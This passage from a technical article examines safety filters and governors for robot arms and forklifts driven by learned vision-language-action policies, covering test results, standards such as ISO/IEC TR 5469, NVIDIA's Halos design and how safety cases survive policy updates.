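English and colleagues' own method builds the limits into the process that generates actions. It avoided collisions in 84% of trials across those eight scenes, compared with 75% for AEGIS. However, its trials in one scene lasted 484 steps on average, while the unfiltered policy's trials apparently ended at 300, so some of its task successes may come from having more time.

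### Why a filtered robot can fail its task

A policy trained on demonstrations works best in situations that resemble them. Suppose every demonstrator moved a sponge straight to a basket, but an obstacle now blocks that path and the filter pushes the arm ten centimetres to the left. The wrist camera shows the table from an unfamiliar angle, so the policy's next action is less reliable. The policy may steer back towards the obstacle, and the filter then pushes the arm away again. If this keeps happening, the robot stays safe but never reaches the basket.

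Huang and colleagues measured this effect on a Franka arm, a common research robot. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every trial. They trained π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on 200 demonstrations per task. The demonstrations included obstacles, but never in the arm's way. Their filter followed the AEGIS method.

The robot hit the obstacle every time without the filter and never with it. But the filter reduced π0.5's success rate from 30% to 5% with the sponge and from 45% to 5% with the drawer. GR00T's success rate fell from 70% to 40% with the drawer but rose from 35% to 40% with the sponge.

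The shift also explains why a filter's results on one benchmark don't predict its effect on another task. If small corrections are enough, the policy can continue from almost the same state. But when every trial requires a detour that no demonstrator made, even a correct intervention can leave the policy unable to complete the task.

### Braking along the policy's own path

One answer, used in the braking shield from Römer and colleagues, is to slow or stop the arm without moving it off its path. The arm arrives later, but the camera images still show the scene from positions the policy chose. The policies in these tests also received only images and joint angles, not speed, so slowing the arm didn't make their inputs unfamiliar.

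Römer and colleagues tested the shield on a Franka arm in three tasks close to people. The arm sorted red blocks while a person took the green ones, picked a block from a moving hand, and brought a fork to the mouth of a printed face. They ran 30 trials of each combination of task and policy, with and without the shield. Across the four combinations, the arm completed 80% of its tasks with the shield and 79% without it.

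The unfiltered policies had a safe success rate of 0%. A violation occurred whenever the arm and a person could have reached the same place while the arm had more energy than the task allowed, even if they never touched. The unfiltered arm was in violation 56% of the time. The shield prevented every violation in 120 trials, including in the feeding task, where the limit was only 0.001 joules. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kg reaches that energy at 2.6 centimetres per second.

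In the sorting task, the robot completed 43% of trials with a barrier-function filter that pushed the arm away from the person's hand, compared with 80% with the shield. With the barrier filter, the arm's recorded paths often left the area covered by the demonstrations. The gap in completion rates was wider in simulation, where a ball moved across the table. Over three simulated tasks with 100 trials each, the robot completed 4% of trials with the barrier filter and 69% with the shield.

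The unfiltered policy completed 91% of those simulated tasks, 22 percentage points more than the shielded policy. Almost all of this difference came from translating the policy's gripper commands into joint movements. When Römer and colleagues kept the translation but switched off the braking, success was still only 70%. The way engineers connect a filter to a policy can therefore reduce task success, even if the filter never intervenes.

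Braking works well when the hazard moves away by itself, as a person's hand usually does, but not in the sponge task, where the obstacle does not move. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around fixed obstacles to future work.

### Training on varied demonstrations

Huang and colleagues' method, InteR-VLA, instead prepares the policy for the places where a filter might push it. In one version, demonstrators do the task without an obstacle but vary the path, for instance by curving left or right. In the other, they steer above, left or right of an obstacle. Each version replaces 150 of the 200 ordinary demonstrations, keeping the total at 200. The table shows the number of safe completions in 20 trials of each combination.

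| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoiding obstacles, with filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The rise from 0% to as much as 90% combines the effects of the filter and the new training. The test design also partly explains the 0%, since an obstacle blocked the path in every trial and nobody had shown the policy how to avoid it. It is fairer to compare rows that use the same filter, where varied training adds between 30 and 85 percentage points, a large effect even for 20 trials.

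Both versions beat ordinary training by at least 20 points on obstacles of new sizes, types and positions. The benefit also transferred between tasks. When π0.5 learned from 100 obstacle-avoiding demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, it safely closed the drawer in 65% of trials, compared with 5% after ordinary training alone.

Huang and colleagues give a simple argument for why this works. Let D₀ be the difference between the situations in ordinary demonstrations and those the filtered robot meets, and D₁ the same difference for varied demonstrations. If varied demonstrations make up a share w of the data, the difference for the mixture is at most:

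(1 − w) × D₀ + w × D₁

With D₀ = 0.8, D₁ = 0.4 and w = 0.75, the result is at most 0.5. So the varied demonstrations bring the training data closer to what the robot will meet whenever D₁ is smaller than D₀. This assumes that the filtered robot's behaviour stays fixed, but a retrained policy moves differently and triggers the filter in different places, so developers still have to test the retrained policy and the filter together.

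Varied training can't replace the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions with the sponge in 65% to 80% of trials with familiar obstacles but only 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, reached a similar result with far more data. They trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations, then tested each model's three training runs ten times on each task. Any violation ended the trial. The best model, π0.5, completed 51% to 63% of the tasks that required it to avoid clutter or a hand holding an object.

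Raising the number of demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 reduced π0.5's collision rate in the hardest hand-avoidance tasks only slightly, from 12.7% to 10.0%. If both figures come from 150 trials, as the set-up implies, the difference is about four collisions. A conventional motion planner that received the exact positions of all objects completed 87% of the tasks without any collisions, so most of the tasks could be done safely.

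Cui and colleagues also tried a filter on a real robot, using a barrier function to correct each sequence of actions that the VLA outputs. They describe the resulting motion as safer and more reliable. A filter that corrects a whole sequence in advance can't respond if someone reaches into the robot's path partway through. Their main results come from simulation, which they acknowledge can't fully reproduce real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people.

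### Why the smallest correction may not be the safest

Barrier-function filters change the policy's command as little as possible. Cao and colleagues tested this rule in their battery-recycling simulation, where the arm must not bring a metal object close to both terminals at once. They ran OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, through 192 trials with each filter, from matching starting positions. The filter in the table rejected any command that would bring the object within 20 millimetres of both terminals.

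| Response to a rejected command | Tasks completed | Trials with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Smallest correction, by barrier function | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| First safe option from a list, smallest changes first | 50.0% | 21.9% |

The smallest correction left the object just outside the forbidden region, where the policy's next command could easily move it inside. The filter and the scoring rule both used a 20-millimetre threshold, so the filter had no margin. Retreating created a margin, and the difference in completed tasks between retreating and making the smallest correction was too small to be statistically reliable.

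Holding still did badly because the terminals stayed in place and the policy kept commanding the arm to cross them, so the filter rejected about a fifth of all commands. Braking can't get a sponge past a fixed obstacle for the same reason. When the arm retreated instead, the filter rejected only 2%. A governor should therefore hold the arm still until a person passes, but back it away from a fixed hazard if the path is clear.

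These results depended on exact measurements from the simulator. When Cao and colleagues gave a related filter carried-object sizes that were typically off by 10 millimetres, the hazard rate rose from 1.6% to 12.0%. Errors twice as large in the terminals' positions had a smaller effect. Underestimating the object's size makes it seem farther from both terminals, which is a particular concern for a VLA that may pick up an object nobody has measured.

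### What the trial counts can show

In the two experiments on Franka arms, Römer and colleagues recorded no safety violations in 120 trials with a filter, and Huang and colleagues recorded none in the 240 filtered trials of their main test. By the rule of three, these results show with 95% confidence only that the violation rate was below 2.5% per trial in the first experiment and 1.25% in the second.

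If a robot meets one such hazard an hour and relies on the filter alone, the filter would have to fail in fewer than one in a million encounters to stay within PL d. Showing this by testing would take 3 million trials without a failure. The filtered sorting trials lasted about 33 seconds on average, so one arm would need about three years of continuous testing. With Agarwal's filter, collisions still occurred in 27% of simulated trials, about 270,000 times the one-in-a-million limit.

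Calculating a failure rate from the components, as engineers do for a governor, wouldn't show how often these research filters fail either. Their failures include the detector missing an obstacle or an ellipsoid being too small, and no table of component failure rates covers those.

Small trials also can't rule out that a filter lowers a robot's success rate. Römer and colleagues measured success rates of 79% and 80% with 120 trials in each condition, which is compatible with a true loss or gain of about ten percentage points.

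The hazards were also easier than many in a workplace. Researchers usually placed one obstacle where they knew it would matter, and Agarwal's obstacle moved at about a thirtieth of the walking speed used to calculate separation distances. Huang and colleagues included harder scenes with two obstacles or an unfamiliar bent shape, where their trained policies safely completed at least 55% of tasks. These experiments are good evidence about which methods deserve more work, but they don't measure how often a filtered robot would injure someone in a kitchen.

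### Filters that depend on the policy's own equipment

The research filters also lack the independence that a safety governor needs. In Agarwal's real-arm test, the policy and the filter ran on different processors in the same laptop, and both used the same external camera. Huang and colleagues also used the policy's cameras to locate obstacles. Any failure of a shared camera is a common-cause failure. For example, if glare hides a glass vase from the camera, the policy may steer towards the vase without the filter correcting the command.

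Sharing a computer also creates timing problems. Agarwal's control loop can pause for about 0.18 seconds after every ten actions while it waits for the policy's next output. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 28 centimetres in that time.

A more serious problem is that when the filter finds no solution, Agarwal's software executes the policy's original command, which is the opposite of how a governor should fail. Agarwal doesn't claim a guarantee for the finished system and suggests adding a safe fallback.

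A safety filter can still reduce the number of hard stops if it is placed above an independent governor. The safety assessment would then not rely on the filter, and for hazards that the governor covers, a filter failure would only make the robot stop more often.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can respect every limit on force, speed and distance and still cause harm, because the danger can come from what objects are and what people use them for. It could slowly pour a glass of water into a laptop, carry a knife past someone's face at a distance that would be fine for a sponge, or hand a patient the wrong medicine.

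In the battery experiment, a contact sensor helped little with such hazards. In one set of scenes, two-thirds of the hazardous events happened without any contact. When Cao and colleagues tried a monitor that reacted only to contact, the hazard rate stayed the same, while the robot lost 17 successful trials and gained 2. The filters that worked had a rule about the two terminals because someone had recognised the danger beforehand.

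Engineers can turn some hazards that depend on what an object is into ordinary limits on motion. Once a controller has data identifying a cup of water and a laptop below it, it can keep the cup out of the space above the laptop and limit how far the cup tilts. A cup 8 centimetres wide, filled to 2.5 centimetres below the rim, starts to spill at about 32 degrees when it is otherwise still. For a knife, the controller could require more distance from people and keep the point turned away from them. Handing over the wrong medicine is harder to prevent this way, because the right and wrong bottles may have the same shape and need exactly the same movement.

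VLAs make this kind of mistake. Cui and colleagues found that some policies avoided every obstacle but then picked up the wrong object, especially when several looked alike. When the objects are bowls, this mistake only causes the task to fail.

### Semantic safety filters

A semantic safety filter tries to work out such limits from the scene. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Schoellig and colleagues, 2025) describes one that builds a three-dimensional map with a label for each object. A large language model then lists the combinations that would be unsafe with the object in the gripper, such as a cup of water above a laptop. Barrier functions turn the list into limits on where the arm may move, how cautiously it must approach and how far it may rotate the object. The researchers demonstrated the filter with an arm that a person steered remotely, and with learned policies in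 a kitchen setting.

A semantic filter can enforce its listed constraints as precisely as ordinary collision avoidance, but it doesn't protect against hazards the language model fails to list. If the model leaves out the laptop, the filter won't act to keep water away from it. Engineers add a governor because they can't vouch for a large learned model, and a semantic filter makes that protection depend on another such model.

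Cui and colleagues gave two robotics models pictures paired with unsafe instructions and counted how often each model refused. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. These rates don't account for wrongful refusals of safe instructions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

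If a robot relied on a model that missed 20% of hazardous instructions, the best rate in that test, it would have to receive such instructions less than once every 200,000 hours to keep misses below one per million hours. That is about 23 years of continuous operation. Some hazards might be that rare, but not those of a kitchen robot that handles knives and hot water every day.

AEGIS only prevents collisions, but it depends on a similar judgement because a vision-language model chooses the one obstacle that the filter guards. In 6 of 624 trials, the model Agarwal used for this step gave the same plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. These errors, in about 1% of trials, didn't change the average collision rate, but they left the real obstacle unprotected and would probably recur wherever that object appeared.

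The objection is weaker if the semantic filter can only add to the restrictions set by an independent governor. If the filter misses a hazard, the force and distance limits still apply, and a false alarm causes a delay. People may still come to rely on the filter and let the robot handle things they would otherwise keep away from it.

Where the consequences are serious, engineers can often avoid the judgement. They can lock knives away from a robot that works near faces. They can also approve a fixed list of forbidden combinations before the robot starts work, although a camera still has to recognise the listed objects. For medicine, a separate scanner can compare the barcode on the bottle with the prescription and keep the gripper closed unless they match.

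## Can the governor itself rely on machine learning?

Engineers can vouch for a governor because it is small enough to examine completely. But a robot that moves freely among people needs a governor that can locate them, and a laser scanner generally can't distinguish a leg from a pallet. A trained neural network often can, from an ordinary camera image, even when someone is crouching or half hidden. If the governor uses such a network, though, its protection again depends on a program that nobody can test exhaustively.

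As with the research filters, component failure rates don't cover this risk, because the network can mistake a kneeling worker for a sack even when every component is working.

### How the standards grade AI in safety functions

ISO and its electrical counterpart IEC addressed the question in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition, notes that established functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it outright. TR 5469 gives an example grading scheme that starts from how directly the AI affects a safety function. The table adds a robot example for each level.

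| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make automatic decisions | A network that detects people and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens to a technician |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that drafts a stopping rule |
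| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | A tool that helps to design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A policy that triggers more or fewer protective stops |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A policy fully separated from the governor |

The scheme also has three technology classes. Existing standards fully cover Class I. They leave gaps for Class II that developers can close with additional methods, such as extra testing. When TR 5469 was published, nobody knew of a sufficient set of methods for Class III. The software libraries a neural network runs on may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

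Existing standards are enough at Level D, whatever the technology class. At every other level, there is no known way to get Class III technology approved. Those levels also allow training only before deployment, which rules out a person detector that keeps learning while in use.

A robot can therefore run a Class III policy if the governor is separate enough for Level D. But a bad policy makes the governor intervene more often, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of Level C. Designers can still argue for Level D if they assume from the start that a hazardous command may arrive at any moment, because the governor's required failure rate then doesn't depend on how well the policy behaves.

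A network that determines whether the robot stops for a person belongs to Level A1, so its developers have to show that it qualifies for Class II. Statistical testing can contribute to the evidence, but it gives a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper bound, and it assumes that the test images resemble those from the workplace.

The testing company Nemko points out that TR 5469 provides guidance, not mandatory requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. DIN, the German standards institute, describes Part 1 in its project entry *Artificial intelligence* as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. These requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 gives guidance on the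 same subjects. BSI adds that the series considers how security threats can affect safety.

TS 22440 is not yet a finished basis for certification. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In June, NVIDIA described the specification as "upcoming". NVIDIA and Agility help to write it, and both plan products that would depend on it. This is normal in standards work, but it gives outside members of the committee good reason to check the requirements closely.

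### NVIDIA's outside-in design

NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics in June 2026. Its "outside-in" design for detecting people uses cameras on the building to supplement the robot's own sensors. According to the company, it works as follows:

1. A trained network detects people and vehicles in the camera images and tracks their positions, speeds and paths. Software turns the tracks into events, such as a person entering a loading area or a forklift crossing a line at a doorway.
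2. A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections, image faults and conditions unlike those in the training data, such as unusually dim light. If it finds a problem, the system restores the robot's onboard protection.
3. An integrator combines events from several cameras. It forwards only events that meet a high confidence threshold, and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A state machine chooses the response. It can stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily mute its onboard protection.

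The state machine runs on a "safety island", an isolated part of NVIDIA's Thor chip. NVIDIA said in a February 2026 product brief that the island has its own processors, memory, power rail and clocks. A safety microcontroller sits outside the chip. NVIDIA rates the chip at up to SIL 2 and the island at up to SIL 3 for random hardware failures.

Isolation keeps the state machine running if the AI software crashes, but it can't correct a false event. If the network misses a worker, the state machine correctly applies its rule to wrong information. The monitor may not catch the error either, because a clear, well-lit image can still contain a person the network doesn't recognise.

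The integrator's filtering also affects the two kinds of message differently. A high confidence threshold is sensible for "the area is empty", because a false message of this kind removes protection. For "a person has entered", the same threshold causes more misses, and discarding a late warning can mean that the person is missed altogether. A safer arrangement would require a fresh confirmation that the area is empty several times a second and restore the protection whenever one failed to arrive. NVIDIA lets customers change both the integrator and the state machine, so each installation needs its own check of this logic.

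### What a missed person costs

NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own sensors can wrongly register the trailer walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's protection. When a worker steps into the area, the system switches the protection back on.

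No camera system can justify NVIDIA's claim that the state machine "always knows whether people are present in the loading area", and the announcement gives no figure for how often the network misses people. A miss is dangerous in this design because the onboard sensors that could have stopped the forklift are muted at that moment.

Suppose workers enter the loading area once every ten hours while the protection is muted, and the system misses one entry in a thousand. An undetected person would then be near an unprotected forklift once every 10,000 hours, a hundred times the highest rate that PL d allows for dangerous failures. On a site with 20 such loading docks running day and night, this would happen about every three weeks. Many of these workers would come to no harm, but only because they happened not to cross the forklift's path.

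To reduce the rate to one in a million hours, the system could miss no more than one entry in 100,000. Showing this would take 300,000 test entries without a miss, by the rule of three. At one staged entry a minute, day and night, the test would last about seven months. Actors entering a loading area on cue may also be easier to detect than a tired worker taking a shortcut.

Slowing the muted forklift gives people more time to get away, but it doesn't make contact safe. A 2,000-kilogram vehicle that pins someone's chest against the trailer wall exceeds the clamping limit at 2 centimetres per second, according to the force calculation used for robot arms.

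NVIDIA describes the trailer example as a safety concept that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected. A safety concept is a plan for achieving safety, so inspecting it doesn't show how often a finished installation fails to detect people. NVIDIA's brief also lists a TÜV Rheinland inspection report for the computing platform.

NVIDIA runs its own accredited inspection laboratory, which checks whether customers have integrated the Halos components correctly. Customers take its report to an outside certifier, who decides whether to issue the final certificate. This avoids repeating the same examination for every robot. But NVIDIA has a commercial interest in products that use its platform, so the value of the process depends on how critically the outside certifier reads the report.

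### May the learned part loosen a limit?

A strict rule would let a learned component in a governor only tighten limits, for example by slowing the robot when the component detects a child. A looser rule would also let it relax limits, as in the trailer.

| Error | Component may only tighten | Component may also loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a person | The conventional limits still apply | The robot may move with reduced protection or none |
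| Reports a person who isn't there | An unnecessary slowdown or stop | The same |

Under TR 5469, a component that is allowed only to tighten limits can qualify for Level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure isn't critical. If the component is also allowed to loosen limits, it moves to Level A1, and its misses count against the safety function.

The stricter rule reduces productivity. When the forklift's scanner detects a trailer wall and triggers a lower speed limit, a network that may only tighten limits can't raise it again, so the forklift still crawls. Most of the commercial appeal of AI detection comes from removing such slowdowns.

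Sometimes a conventional sensor can confirm that loosening a limit is safe. A trailer has solid walls and usually one open end, so a light curtain across the entrance could detect anyone who walks in after the forklift. Someone would also have to check that nobody was already inside. The cameras could request muting, but the safety controller would allow it only while the curtain was unbroken. This is harder in an open aisle, where people can approach from any direction.

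### Why more frames don't multiply the protection

A camera takes many pictures of a person walking past, which makes a mediocre detector look better than it is. Suppose a network misses people in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone five frames in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million.

But successive frames are nearly the same picture. If the network misses a worker because he is kneeling behind a pallet, it will probably miss him in the next frame too. Suppose that 1% of people appear in such difficult conditions and the network misses them in 95% of frames, while it misses everyone else in about 4%. The average is still 5%. The probability of missing someone five times in a row is now:

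0.01 × 0.95⁵ + 0.99 × 0.041⁵ ≈ 0.0077

That is about one in 130, about 25,000 times the figure for independent misses. Waiting for 20 frames reduces it only to about one in 280, and the person can walk closer during the delay.

Testers should therefore count encounters with people, not frames. A recording with 100,000 frames of ten people is evidence about roughly ten encounters.

Several cameras have the same problem if they all feed one network. Another viewing angle helps when a pallet hides the worker, but not when the network fails to recognise someone carrying a large box. This is a common-cause failure, like those in two-channel hardware. The measures listed in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition include different teams, training data, labelling rules and types of sensor. Adding a radar would probably help more than another camera, because a radar's misses have different causes.

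### Filters that learn what a hazard looks like

For some hazards, a learned component may be the only practical option because nobody can write down the limit. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The bag changes shape as it moves, and no simple formula predicts when the sweets will fall out.

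Their method starts with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change them. People label recorded images as failures or not. The researchers then train a second network to estimate the Hamilton-Jacobi value of each action, meaning how far the robot can stay from a spill if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. During operation, the filter compares thousands of actions in about 10 milliseconds. From those that keep this value high enough, it chooses the one closest to the policy's command.

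Earlier filters of this type learned a yes-or-no boundary between failure and safety. Their values hardly changed until a spill was close, and then the filters switched abruptly to a backup policy. Nakamura and colleagues penalised sudden jumps during training, so the value now declines gradually as a spill gets closer. They also trained the filter on the task policy's actions, because it has to judge those actions.

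They tested the filters on a policy that had deliberately learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations, with 60 trials per filter.

| Filter | Spilled | Failed to lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to backup policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual correction | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but stalled the robot each time, while gradual correction turned most of the would-be spills into successful lifts. This is a useful gain on a problem that distance limits can't address. There were no spills in 60 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as 5%. The paper acknowledges that its learned components rule out a formal guarantee. The filter also uses the same cameras as the policy.

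A filter trained only on spills has not learned to prevent other hazards. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried to train one filter that accepts a written rule, such as "avoid the milk box". In 50 simulated scenes where an arm had to move a block, their camera-based filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped away dropped from 62% to 6%.

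The filter partly followed the wording. In separate tests of the block-moving task, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of trials and touched a permitted one in 74%. With objects absent from the filter's training, collisions with the forbidden object doubled to 52%. The research shows that one network can represent several rules, but these collision rates are much too high for a governor.

Tabbara and colleagues also asked whether vision-language models could replace the people who label failures. They tested eleven models on 250 images in which a robot had broken a rule and 250 in which it hadn't. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall but detected only 56% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 86%, but it also reported a failure in 64% of the safe images. Two models raised no false alarms but missed every failure, so a developer who checked only for false alarms would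 have rated them perfect.

### A filter that uses the policy's own attention

A collision filter needs to know which object the robot is supposed to touch, because it must treat that object differently from the obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets this information from inside the policy. A VLA contains many attention heads, small calculations that determine how strongly each part of an image influences the output. In π0.5, the researchers found one that concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach.

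The KNOWS filter adds up this attention for each object over the most recent frames and divides the total by the object's area in the image. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the filter can update its choice 20 times a second.

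Park and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on SafeLIBERO, to which they added moving obstacles. They compared it with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position once, at the start of each trial. The table shows averages over the benchmark's four task groups.

| Filter | Fixed obstacles: collisions | Fixed obstacles: safe completions | Moving obstacles: collisions | Moving obstacles: safe completions |
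|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle located once | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

When obstacles moved, the comparison filter kept guarding the place where the obstacle had been, so any filter that tracked the obstacle would probably have beaten it. The large gain KNOWS made there therefore doesn't show that attention is the best way to find the target. With fixed obstacles, where tracking matters little, KNOWS had slightly more collisions than the comparison filter. Its advantage is that it identifies the target without running another large model.

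The weakness is that the filter removes protection from whatever object the policy is heading for. Suppose the policy mistakes a person's hand for the sponge it should pick up. The policy's attention moves to the hand, so the filter classifies the hand as the target and lets the arm touch it. An independent filter could catch this error, but KNOWS repeats it.

The paper's data suggest that the attention signal is less reliable when the policy does badly. In 80 trials, attention to the correct object early in the task was usually stronger in successful trials than in failed ones. This is a drawback for a governor, because protection should be strongest when the policy is wrong, although Park and colleagues see it as an advantage because a better policy should produce a better filter. Attention could still be useful for choosing among ordinary objects if a separate detector always keeps people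 on the list of obstacles.

### Two boards with the same network

Another approach uses AI to detect people but surrounds it with ordinary safety engineering. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from two inexpensive computer boards. Each board has its own memory, power supply and watchdog, and runs a trained person detector. The boards exchange regular signals and check each other's voltage. A fixed rule stops the robot when a person comes too close.

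A large language model helped to write that rule during development but plays no part while the robot is working. It extracted the relevant quantities from ISO 13849, and the team turned them into this condition:

distance ≥ relative speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

The rule is simple enough to check, but it is too weak. In the earlier separation example, the person and robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, the delay is 0.1 seconds and the braking distance is 0.15 metres. The rule requires 0.49 metres of separation. The standard separation formula requires 0.89 metres, even without its allowances for reach and measurement errors, because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. ISO 13849 contains no separation formula, so it was the wrong source for a distance. Huang and colleagues do state that engineers must verify the extracted rules.

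The hardware results are better. Over 10,000 cycles, the time from camera image to safety signal averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene, and never exceeded 58. When the researchers simulated faults, the system detected a stalled neural processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38. It took 2 seconds to report a sensor fault because the team set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. After a serious fault, a board takes about 40 seconds to restart, and the other board works alone during that time.

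At the average speed, 10,000 cycles take only about six minutes, so the longest delay in the test may not be the longest possible. More importantly, if both boards run the same network on similar images, they will tend to miss the same people. The paper reports no miss rate for people. It presents the system as a route towards PL d and doesn't claim certification.

### Does safety have to be deterministic?

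Many safety engineers would keep trained networks out of safety functions altogether. The main objection to using them is that nobody can state in advance which people a network will detect. The maker of a safety scanner can specify the smallest object it detects at a given range, and an inspector can check this with a test piece. A network can't be checked this way because no test piece represents every person in every posture. Huang and colleagues describe a different conflict, between probabilistic AI and standards that require deterministic behaviour. But TR 5469 acknowledges that many AI systems are deterministic once trained, so randomness is a weaker objection here, as it is with learned policies.

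NVIDIA takes the opposite position, that traditional safety methods can't work once robots leave structured spaces. This goes too far, because a robot with a conventional scanner can work in an open warehouse, where its unnecessary stops mainly reduce output, not safety. NVIDIA's argument is stronger where conventional sensors have gaps, such as when an arm reaches over a scanner's plane or a person lies on the floor beside a walking robot. A network that is only allowed to tighten limits can reduce the risk in those gaps even if it isn't fully trusted.

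The choice will soon matter for humanoids. Agility Robotics plans to run AI detection of people on NVIDIA's hardware inside Digit 5, its model for work without barriers. This is looser protection than the fence around earlier models. If a conventional sensor can also stop the robot at a safe distance, people the AI misses will still be protected. Without such a sensor, Agility will need evidence from a very large number of encounters to show how often the AI misses people.

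Agility proposes that developers who use AI in safety functions should measure its performance and failures before deployment, then keep monitoring it in use in case conditions change. Monitoring is difficult because a detector keeps no record of the people it misses. A second type of sensor can reveal many of these misses by registering a person where the detector found none.

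## How can a robot be certified when its policy keeps changing?

A certificate covers one version of a product, but developers may retrain a learned policy every few weeks. If every new version needed a full assessment, updates would be delayed or assessments would become less thorough. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the policy out of the certificate. They assume the policy may issue any command, show that the governor still keeps the robot within its limits, and have only the governor certified. However, some changes to the robot, and even some policy updates, invalidate the assumptions behind this argument.

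### A safety case for one arm

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a VLA controls an arm that packs boxes at a bench. Fences close off three sides, and a light curtain guards the fourth, 1.24 metres from the nearest point the arm may reach. The approval covers a blunt gripper, loads of up to 5 kilograms and hand speeds of up to 1 metre per second.

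The claim is that, unless the governor fails, the arm stops before anyone can reach it, whatever the policy commands. The claim depends on these premises.

| Premise | Evidence | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy may send any command at any moment | None needed, since this assumes the worst | Nothing |
| The policy's computer can't change a limit or block a stop | Circuit diagrams, tests with that computer crashed or flooding the network | A new connection between the policy and the governor |
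| The arm stops within 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres of starting to brake | Stopping tests at full speed, load and reach | A heavier load, a longer or heavier tool, worn brakes |
| Nobody can reach the arm without breaking the light curtain | Inspection of the fences, tests of the curtain | A moved bench, a gap in the fence |
| The governor fails dangerously less than once in a million hours | Failure rates of its parts, review of its software | New hardware, a changed safety program |
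| The moving arm is the only serious hazard | Risk assessment of the task | A new tool, object or task |

Nothing in the table depends on how well the policy packs boxes. A retrained policy may send dangerous commands more often, but the safety case already allows for that. An update invalidates the safety case if it teaches the arm to fill cups with boiling water, which can scald someone even if the arm obeys every speed limit. An update that leads the arm to lift boxes heavier than 5 kilograms also invalidates it, unless the governor measures the load and enforces that limit.

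A hardware change can invalidate the safety case even if the software stays the same. If a heavier load raises the moving mass by 20% and the brakes exert the same force, the arm needs 0.36 seconds and 18 centimetres to stop. The required separation grows from 1.24 to 1.37 metres, so the curtain is 13 centimetres too close, although every part still works.

### Which updates need a new assessment

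For the arm at the bench, a developer could sort four possible updates as follows.

| Update | Reassess? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations of packing the same boxes | No | Tools, loads and connections stay the same |
| A different VLA that sends joint targets over the same connection | No | The case already assumes any command |
| A new skill, cutting tape with a blade | Yes | A blade can cut someone who reaches in after the arm has stopped |
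| A camera network that mutes the light curtain when it detects nobody | Yes | The network becomes part of the governor |

Someone still has to check that an update described as "more demonstrations" contains nothing else. The developer also has to test whether the new policy works well without triggering constant stops.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes a similar distinction. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. This would apply to a warehouse operator that teaches its robot arm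 to use a blade and has to alter the safety control system to add a protective device.

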